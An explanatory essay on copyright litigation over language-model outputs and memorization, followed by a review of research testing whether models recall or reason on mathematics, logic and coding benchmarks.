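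An author who claims infringement must show that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to its protected parts. Stein held that the complaint clearly alleged copying, since it claimed that OpenAI had access to the books and that ChatGPT's outputs were based on them. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* reports that he judged similarity by the "more discerning observer" test. A judge using this test imagines an ordinary reader who ignores stock characters, stock themes and abstract ideas and compares only what copyright protects. Stein added that the ordinary test, without this filtering, would have led to the same result.

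Stein's main example was a summary of *A Game of Thrones*. Cullen and Dykman's *AI Lawsuits Are Coming* says the summary covered Ned Stark's appointment as the king's chief adviser, Bran's fall, the betrayals in the capital, Jon Snow's service in the Night's Watch and the hatching of Daenerys's dragons. Stein wrote that a more discerning observer could easily find it substantially similar to the novel, because it conveyed the book's tone and feel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes of the original". Themes seem out of place in that list, since they are too abstract for copyright to protect, so the conclusion has to rest on plot and characters. In another passage, which Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI’s motion to dismiss claim* (2025) quotes, Stein listed setting, plot and characters instead.

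In the other example, according to eWeek's *George R.R. Martin Sues Microsoft and OpenAI for Infringement*, a user asked for a detailed outline that would take the story in a different direction from Martin's books. ChatGPT proposed an alternative sequel to *A Clash of Kings* called "A Dance with Shadows". Stein found that a jury could also consider this outline substantially similar, since it used Martin's setting, characters and plot.

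ChatGPT's outline for a sequel put Martin's characters and world into situations that do not appear in his novels, much as an image generator puts Van Gogh's brushwork on a container ship. By the usual standards, ChatGPT had generalized. The outline could still infringe, because copyright in a well-developed character extends to new stories about that character.

### Why news summaries fared differently

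Stein had reached the opposite result in April 2025, when he dismissed a similar claim in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit publisher, had complained that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot produced abridged versions of its articles, most of them bulleted lists of an article's facts. Stein held that no reasonable jury could find these substantially similar to the articles, because they presented the facts in a different order and in different sentences, and differed in style, tone and length.

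The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because Martin invented the events in his novel, while a reporter does not own the events in a news story. After filtering, a news story has almost nothing left but its wording and arrangement. American courts have held that even isolated details of a fictional world count as expression. In 1998 the Second Circuit ruled against the publisher of a trivia book about the television comedy *Seinfeld* because the show's writers had invented the "facts" it tested.

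However, the distinction between the rulings is not entirely clear. Diab (2026), in *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*, points out that two of the news summaries contained long word-for-word extracts, which even thin protection should cover. He also describes a November 2025 ruling in which Colleen McMahon, another judge of the same court, refused to dismiss publishers' claims against the AI company Cohere. Many of the outputs in that case were nearly identical to the articles, and one repeated eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* piece with minor changes. That result fits well with thin protection, under which news publishers can object when a chatbot repeats their wording but have a much weaker case when it reports the same facts in its own words.

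A neural network may store real and invented events in the same way. For both Ned Stark's execution and Anne Boleyn's, a model learns a name, an event and the connection between them. Neither fact can be worked out from a general rule, and each might take about the same number of bits to store. Examining the weights would not reveal that one of these facts is a novelist's expression.

### The objection from Wikipedia

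The law professor Matthew Sag, in *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, called the October ruling an assault on the idea-expression distinction in fiction. Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* quotes his comparison of ChatGPT's summary with Wikipedia's plot summary. ChatGPT's has about 580 words and Wikipedia's about 800, and both cover the same three storylines and the main revelations. If ChatGPT's summary is substantially similar to the novel, Wikipedia's must be too, along with thousands of others.

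Sag also objects to the precedents. Stein had called the summary conceptually similar to, though less detailed than, the summaries in two earlier cases. One case concerned a 128-page guide to the television series *Twin Peaks*, and the other a set of children's books that retold famous novels. Sag considers "less detailed" an understatement. ChatGPT's summary has less than one word for each of the 694 pages of *A Game of Thrones*.

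The objection about length is the stronger one. Under Hand's reasoning, similarity depends on how much of the incident remains, and a 580-word summary leaves out nearly all of it. So short a text seems unlikely to convey the tone and feel of so long a novel. The comparison with Wikipedia shows how far the ruling might reach but does not prove it wrong. A volunteer's summary and a chatbot's should get the same answer on similarity, and the answer could be that both take protected material. The chatbot's summary is also more specific than what Nichols tried to claim. It names the characters and tells, in order, what each does, so it falls between detailed events and outline on the ladder, close to where Hand expected people to disagree.

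The ruling also decided less than some reactions implied. On a motion to dismiss, a judge takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true and considers only whether a reasonable jury could find for them. The claim that summaries are "very likely infringing", which Techdirt reported as the ruling, is Sag's reading of the opinion. Stein relied on two outputs and noted that most of the others were much less detailed. He took no view on fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying depending on factors such as its purpose and market effect.

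In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the main issues without a trial. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that ChatGPT's summaries of the plaintiffs' books are no different from those anyone can read free online. This supports the company's claim that the summaries do no harm to sales, but it is a poor answer on similarity, since the existence of other summaries doesn't make ChatGPT's any less similar to the books. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported on 11 November that the motions were still awaiting a decision. Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outside organizations and individuals five days earlier.

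### Is the model itself a copy?

Besides challenging what ChatGPT writes, some plaintiffs argue that a trained model is itself a copy of the works it has memorized, even before anyone types a prompt. In American law, a copy is a material object from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, with a machine if necessary. A music file qualifies even though people need a player to hear it.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, define memorization with this question in mind. They say a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Any method of reconstruction counts, so the definition includes text that a chatbot's safeguards normally block. Memorization happens during training, and a recited passage is evidence that it happened. Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude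 that a model is a copy, in copyright's sense, of whatever it has memorized, but they take no position on whether such copies are lawful.

This definition covers only the lowest level of abstraction. ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* is not a near-exact copy of any part of the novel, so it is not evidence that the model has memorized the book in this sense.

OpenAI has argued that the *New York Times* obtained copies of its articles from ChatGPT only by manipulating it, and the economist Tyler Cowen mocked the newspaper's complaint by comparing the model to a toothpick. Someone who measures a toothpick precisely enough, writes the length in binary and translates it into letters can produce any message, including today's front page, by choosing the right measurement. On this view, the copying is in the prompt, and the model's maker has done nothing wrong, just as the toothpick's maker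 has not.

The comparison fails because a toothpick's length can hold very little information. A toothpick 6 centimetres long is about 600 million atoms long, so measuring it to the nearest atom gives about 29 bits, enough for three letters in ordinary computer text. The rest of the message would have to come from the instructions for reading it. In the newspaper's complaint, GPT-4 received between one sentence and several paragraphs of an article and continued it for hundreds of words, with only scattered differences from the original. The prompts did not contain those words, so they must have come from the model.

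Haviv and colleagues have a better version of the objection. They accept that a model holds information about its training data but deny that this makes the model a copy. They argue that an encrypted file whose key nobody has contains as much information as the original but is arguably not a copy. Courts have treated PDF and MP3 files as copies because standard software reliably opens them. But researchers who extract text from a model often need to know the text already. In one study, they obtained passages of *The Great Gatsby* by supplying other passages from it. Scientists can also partly reconstruct a picture from a brain scan of someone looking at it, but nobody concludes that the brain contains a copy.

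This is more convincing the less the person writing the prompt has to contribute. Describing a model as a store of a novel is hard to justify if it needs half a page of the text to produce the next sentence. But if a song's title is enough to produce the whole lyric, then for that song the model works much like a file that standard software can open. Both cases can occur in the same model for different works.

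OpenAI's brief claims that its models do not store any particular excerpt during pretraining, which only makes small adjustments to their parameters. That describes how training works, but Cooper and Grimmelmann would reply that enough small adjustments can leave a passage recoverable. The brief also claims that at most 0.00007 percent of ChatGPT's conversation logs, or 7 in 10 million, reproduced text from the plaintiffs' books, typically a few dozen words. This figure is relevant to how often users receive copied text, but it is weak evidence about how much the models have memorized, because most people who use ChatGPT never ask about these books and OpenAI also works to prevent such outputs.

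### Munich and London

European courts have given different answers. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, in its case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in response to simple requests, and the court considered the texts too long for the match to be a coincidence. It held that the models contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the lyrics existed only as values spread across many parameters. OpenAI has appealed. In July 2026 GEMA also won in Munich against Suno, whose program generates songs.

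One week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, but ruled that Stable Diffusion was not one because the model did not store any of the copyright works and never had. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025.

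The two courts considered different evidence, although commentators often present their rulings as opposites. The Munich court had evidence that the model output particular lyrics almost in full. Getty's argument in London concerned how Stability AI had made the model, and did not depend on showing that particular photographs were still inside it. Haviv and colleagues note that Getty did get the generator to reproduce its trademark, but only by imitating the exact wording of real Getty captions. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, both outcomes could be correct, because a language model could be a copy of nine songs while an image generator is not a copy of the photographs at issue. The courts do disagree in their general descriptions of what a model contains, and the appeals may settle some of that.

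### Style has no place on the ladder

A personal style is hard to place among the six levels because it can go with any content, as a genre can, but can also be as distinctive as a paragraph. Even so, American courts have fairly consistently refused to protect style by itself. A federal court explained in 1972 that Picasso could hold the copyright in a Cubist portrait of three women, but that other artists could still paint three women in a Cubist style if they did not copy the particulars of his picture.

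Style can still help prove that someone copied a particular work. In 1987 another federal court considered a poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* that resembled a famous *New Yorker* cover by Saul Steinberg. The cover shows a few blocks of Manhattan in detail, with the rest of the world shrinking into the distance. The poster used similar lettering and the same arrangement, with Moscow on the horizon, and it copied details of several buildings. The court described style as one ingredient of expression and ruled for Steinberg. The poster's artist could lawfully have drawn a different scene in Steinberg's thin, whimsical line.

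The law is therefore clear here, although the technical evidence is mixed. By the removal test, each adapter that Ren and colleagues trained depended on one artist's work. A new picture in that artist's style would still normally be lawful, as long as it did not reproduce a particular painting's content or composition. That condition matters in practice because image generators tend to associate an artist's name with the artist's usual subjects as well as the style.

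Training a model may infringe copyright even if none of the resulting pictures does. To train a model on an artist's style, a developer first has to copy the works onto a computer, and the artist may have a claim over those copies.

### Can the ladder measure memorization?

The ladder could serve as a rough scale for memorization in models, because each step up leaves out more of the book and so takes fewer bits. Suppose *A Game of Thrones* is 400,000 tokens long and needs 3 bits per token beyond what general knowledge of English supplies. The exact text then takes 1.2 million bits. At the same rate, an 800-token summary takes 2,400 bits, and a one-sentence theme takes perhaps 50. The levels also roughly follow the removal test. A model could learn the genre from other fantasy novels, but it could not learn of Bran's fall without this book or something written about it.

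But copyright protection does not depend on the number of bits. A short poem takes very few bits and is protected, while a new scientific theory may take thousands to state and nobody can own it, however original. The plots of a novel and of a news report can take the same number of bits, yet the law treats them differently. Copyright protects an author's original choices of expression, whereas measures of memorization depend on what a network retained. Haviv and colleagues therefore hold that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. Both claims are plausible, since a model that recites *Romeo and Juliet* has memorized it but does not infringe, because the play is out of copyright, and the outline of "A Dance with Shadows" might infringe without reproducing a sentence by Martin.

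Models may still help with filtering. Several of the same researchers proposed in 2024 that courts use generative models to estimate how generic an expression is. A model is trained on far more books and pictures than any judge has seen, so what it produces readily is likely to be common. In one version for images, they searched for artificial words that would make Stable Diffusion reproduce a given picture, and counted how many it took. Pictures made of familiar elements need fewer words than unusual ones. An expert on stock scenes makes a similar estimate by recalling how many other works contain the same device.

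This is difficult because a model learns how often something occurs in its training data, and things can be common for different reasons. A boy wizard with a lightning-shaped scar appears in a great many documents, nearly all of them about one series of books. A model needs very little prompting to produce him, but he is not a stock character. Names can also mislead, because chatbots overuse some that few novelists choose, such as Elias. A fair measure would have to count independent works instead of documents, and use a model that reflects human writing more closely than a post-trained chatbot does. Even then, rarity would not prove originality. A telephone number may appear in only one directory, but the Supreme Court held in 1991 that an ordinary alphabetical listing of numbers isn't original enough for copyright.

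Sarah Scheffler, Eran Tromer and Mayank Varia went further in 2022 and proposed a measure of substantial similarity itself. It is based on description length, the idea behind the compression view of memorization. In simplified form,

*similarity = bits to describe the new work using only the original's unprotected elements − bits to describe it using the whole original*

The subtraction gives the number of bits that the original's protected expression saves. Superficial changes barely affect this number. If someone replaces every name in a novel, the new version looks different throughout, but it can be produced from the original with a short list of replacements. The measure also doesn't count similarities that come from shared ideas or stock scenes, because those are available in both descriptions. Scheffler and colleagues applied their framework to several leading cases and got results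 consistent with the rulings. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since they knew the outcomes in advance and nobody can calculate the shortest possible description of a novel.

The formula has the same structure as the measurement of unintended memorization with a reference model, and the same weakness. Someone has to decide which elements count as unprotected. Suppose describing ChatGPT's summary takes 300 bits for someone who has the novel and 2,400 for someone who has only the genre and theme. Martin's protected expression then saves 2,100 bits. If the outline also counts as unprotected, the 2,400 might drop to 1,200, and the saving to 900. The difference depends entirely on whether the outline of *A Game of Thrones* is an idea or Martin's expression of one, a boundary Hand believed nobody could fix.

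## Mathematics and coding problems: recall or reasoning

Mia has 27 stickers and buys 14 more. How many does she have now? A chatbot that answers 41 may have added the numbers, or it may have memorized the answer because this exact question was in its training data. It may also have recalled a method, such as adding the numbers in any question of the form "has some, buys more", without being able to tell when adding is wrong.

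Researchers try to separate these possibilities by changing the question:

| Change | Correct answer | What success suggests | What failure may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers: 36 and 25 | 61 | the model has a method and not just one answer | it stored the old answer, or it made a slip in adding |
| An extra sentence: "Five of the new stickers are smaller than the rest" | 41 | it can tell which numbers matter | it follows a routine that the wording triggers, or it took the sentence as a hint |
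| A new rule: all numbers are in base 9 | 42 | it can adapt its method | its method works only in base 10, or it has had too little practice with base 9 |

In base 9, each place is worth nine times the one to its right. Adding 7 and 4 gives eleven, which is one nine and two ones, so the last digit is 2 and the 1 carries over.

None of these changes is enough alone. For instance, a model that had stored the answer "41" would still pass a test that only added an irrelevant sentence, so a good test of this kind also uses new numbers.

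### Changing the rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested four language models on 11 kinds of task, each in a familiar version and in versions with a changed rule. In the changed versions, the models had to add in unusual bases, run programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list positions from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The researchers also checked whether the models had understood each new rule. In arithmetic, for example, they asked which number follows a given one in the new base.

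GPT-4 was the best of the four models overall. The table shows how often it added two-digit numbers correctly when told to think step by step:

| Base | No worked examples (percent) | 16 worked examples (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 could give the next base-9 number 90 percent of the time, so misunderstanding the rule explains only a small part of its failure in base 9. It also did worse on altered versions of the other tasks. Its accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 73.5 to 24.8 percent in the invented version of Python, and its accuracy on logic problems fell from 98.8 to 82.7 percent when the premises contradicted common sense.

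Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures that worked only under familiar conditions. One sign is that all four models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. However, it is hard to make two versions of a task equally difficult, and people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9. Wu and colleagues reply that people can usually manage an unfamiliar rule given enough time.

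The results with worked examples are better evidence of a general method than the paper's conclusion suggests. There are more than 5,000 pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so 16 examples can't supply a table of answers. They must have helped GPT-4 use something it had already learned about carrying. GPT-4 also added four-digit numbers correctly 83.4 percent of the time in base 10, compared with 14.6 percent in base 9. A model is unlikely to have stored the 81 million possible base-10 sums, so a well-practised method that GPT-4 struggled to transfer is a more likely explanation for this difference than memorization, which is how Wu and colleagues interpret it. They also say that reasoning and reciting can coexist, and they found that models that did better on the familiar tasks usually did better on the altered ones too.

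### New numbers and irrelevant sentences

GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. Because it is on the web, a model may have trained on its test questions. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers in 50 ways. They then added sentences that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. These are the percentages of correct answers for 4 of the 25 models they tested:

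| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers in the problems barely affected the strongest models' scores, so stored answers can't be the main source of those scores. Weaker models' scores dropped more, which might mean that some of the original problems were in their training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 21 of the 25 models scored unusually well on the original problems compared with the new versions.

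That comparison is statistically fragile. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* objects that Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the original 100 problems as exact. A model that can solve 87 percent of such problems will often score three or four points higher or lower on a particular 100. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant if the original score also counts as a sample, but they dispute that this matters much for their argument. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, which retested 20 models, likewise found that many of the drops were statistically weak and that biases in the new dataset accounted for part of them.

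The drops in accuracy after an irrelevant sentence is added are far too large for this objection to apply. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models had learned to subtract when they saw such phrases because similar phrases in their training data required it. Showing some models eight solved versions of the same problem first did not help. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning logically.

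Another explanation is that the models took the extra sentence as a hint. In a school problem nearly every number matters, so a solver might assume that the author mentioned the small kiwis for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a forum post, tested this in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with irrelevant sentences, so the post used Opus 4.6 to write new ones. On all 945 usable problems, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added sentence was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. It rejected, for example, a sentence saying that three of a basketball player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could well change the total. On the 117 problems that passed, accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points,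 and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence that irrelevant information no longer causes a collapse in leading models. GPT-4o also did well on the filtered problems, so ambiguous wording may have caused much of its original drop. However, a sentence that confuses one language model may also confuse another, so the filter could have removed fair but difficult problems along with the ambiguous ones. When Opus 4.6 did the filtering, it kept about three times as many problems, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Ambiguity also explains errors on some problems less well than on others. The kiwi question asked only how many kiwis Oliver had, so the small ones still counted.

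### Knights and knaves

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Anna says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ben were a knight, Anna would be one too, but then her statement about him would be false. Ben must therefore be a knave and Anna a knight. If Ben instead says "At least one of us is a knave", the answer is reversed. This would be true if Ben were a knave, and knaves can't tell the truth, so Ben is a knight and Anna is a knave.

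A small change to such a puzzle can thus produce a new answer that requires the same kind of reasoning. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used this to define a memorization score:

*score = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved both before and after a change) ÷ all puzzles*

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 50 of them after a change, its score is 0.40.

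The researchers further trained Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini on up to 1,000 puzzles at each level of difficulty. GPT-4o mini learned nearly all its training puzzles. On puzzles with eight people, the memorization score was about 0.5, so when a detail changed, the models failed many of the training puzzles they had solved before. When the researchers reversed the roles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, the models got almost every answer wrong.

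Yet as the models memorized more, they also got better at puzzles they had never seen. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers, GPT-4o mini solved 52 percent of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Guessing would solve one in 256. There are around 10<sup>24</sup> different puzzles of this size, so the model can't have relied on having seen the new ones. Training on puzzles with one number of people also generally helped the models solve puzzles with other numbers. A simple classifier using Llama 3's internal activations could tell true statements about a puzzle from false ones almost perfectly, although the model had been trained only on the final answers.

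A high memorization score therefore doesn't show that a model is recalling answers instead of reasoning. A model with an unreliable method will fail some altered puzzles even if it has memorized nothing, because each one is a new puzzle. The failure with reversed roles probably has a different cause. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models had learned from ordinary text that knights are honourable, which would be a general association rather than a memory of particular puzzles.

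The experiment also predates most current models. Of the ordinary models that Xie and colleagues tested without extra training, the best solved at most 11 percent of eight-person puzzles. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, already solved 86 percent.

### Which documents an answer depends on

Altering a question tests how far a model's ability extends. To find where that ability came from, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) examined the training data in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change without a particular training document. For each of two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics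 problems.

For factual questions, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger. Answers to mathematics problems almost never appeared in the most influential documents, even when they were somewhere among the 5 million documents.

Documents that influenced one mathematics answer tended to influence others of the same type. One task was to find the slope of a line through two points. For the points (2, 3) and (5, 15), the slope is (15 − 3) ÷ (5 − 2) = 4. A document that explains this formula, or a program that applies it, is useful for any other pair of points. Such documents ranked among the 100 most influential for most slope questions. Computer code was also much more common among the influential documents than in the training data overall.

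The models also relied less on any single document for mathematics than for facts. This alone is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model could memorize an answer such as 7 − 4 = 3 from thousands of documents without depending on any one of them. It is more persuasive that the same documents had a similar influence on problems with different numbers, because a memorized answer to one slope problem doesn't help solve the next.

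The evidence has other limits. Influence functions require many approximations in models of this size, although in a smaller check, removing documents they ranked highly reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. The mathematics problems were also easy, as Ruis and colleagues chose types that the models already solved at least 80 percent of the time. Their results support the idea that models learn procedures from examples, but leave open whether the models can combine procedures to solve harder problems.

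*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) supports the idea with an experiment in which models were trained on abstract data with clear rules but no subject matter before being trained on ordinary language, code or mathematics. This early training improved what the models learned afterwards. The abstract data contained no facts or answers for later tests, so the benefit must have come from something more general.

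### Coding tests with leaked answers

Programmers publish a lot of code, including solutions to the problems that researchers use to test models. Djiré and colleagues looked for signs that such solutions had leaked into the training data of eight open models, using 19 benchmarks. They reworded the instructions or renamed the variables in a program, in five steps of increasing strength, and recorded the largest fall in performance from one step to the next. On their scale, a score near 0 means the changes hardly affected performance.

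The model StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems, while most models stayed below 0.4 on most tests of writing code. This may mean StarCoder had memorized solutions from APPS. More surprisingly, scores were low on two benchmarks that researchers had long suspected of leaking into training data. Models scored between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on the other repair benchmarks. They scored below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of fixes for known security flaws.

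Djiré and colleagues suggest that models may have learned general patterns from these two collections. They also suggest that a model may have seen many slightly different copies of the same bug and learned to tolerate small changes around it. Renaming a program's variables or rewording its instructions leaves its logic intact, and in the knights-and-knaves experiment, models did better with new wording than with new logic. A low score on Djiré and colleagues' test is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark has not leaked.

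In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, then one of the best-known coding benchmarks. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real software project, and a model has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions. The company said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

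These two faults can reinforce each other, so that a test favors recall over reasoning. Suppose a test works only if a new function has a particular name, and the instructions never mention that name. A model that remembers the published repair will pass, while a model that works out an equally good repair will probably choose another name and fail. But a model that scores high on a leaked benchmark may still be able to program, just as a student who has seen the exam paper may still know the subject.

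### Problems without a published answer

Researchers can avoid leaked answers by testing models on problems that nobody has solved. In September 2026 the research organization Epoch AI tested models on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems named after the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget.

A model can't have memorized a published solution to an open problem, because there isn't one. Two correct solutions are enough to make this point. The failures on the other 66 problems are poor evidence against reasoning, since mathematicians had not solved them either. But the argument depends on the problems being open. A list may call a problem unsolved only because its maintainers missed a solution in an obscure paper, and a model may have trained on that paper.

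A new solution may still consist of known methods. A model could recognize that an open problem resembles a solved one, recall the technique from that proof, and adjust a few steps. Mathematicians often work this way, and nobody would call the result recitation, but it takes less originality than inventing a technique. You can't tell which of the two the model did just from knowing that the problem was open. An expert would have to compare the proof with earlier ones and judge how much of it was new. A problem can also remain open mainly because few people have tried it, and a routine method may then be enough to solve it.

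### How far a method reaches

A single answer can involve both recall and reasoning. Du and colleagues found that their small transformers often calculated the right digit before giving a memorized wrong one. They suggest that if a small change to the question disrupts the memory, the model may give the calculated answer instead.

A more informative question is how many problems a model's method can solve. A stored "41" answers one question, carrying in base 10 solves any ordinary addition problem, and a method based on place value works in every base. The model learned each of these from its training data, so they differ in how widely they apply, not in whether the model retained something. On this view, GPT-4 in 2023 had a method for addition that went well beyond stored answers but transferred poorly to base 9 without examples. The models that learned knights-and-knaves puzzles had a method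 that worked on many new puzzles but failed when the roles changed.

A critic can reply that success on varied problems does not show whether a model uses one general method or many narrow ones. A model with separate routines for bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 would pass every arithmetic test that Wu and colleagues set, even if it had never learned place value. Researchers can also test only the variations they think of, and once they publish a test, later models may be trained on it. A company with enough data could keep adding routines, and its model would appear to reason better each year.

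This objection is right about the limits of behavioural tests. Researchers settled the question for small networks that do modular addition by working out the algorithm from the weights, but they have no equally complete account of how a large model solves a difficult problem. Still, a model with separate routines for four bases should fail in base 13, while one with a method based on place value should succeed. Repeated success on variations that a model is unlikely to have trained on therefore makes separate routines a less plausible explanation, though it never rules them out.
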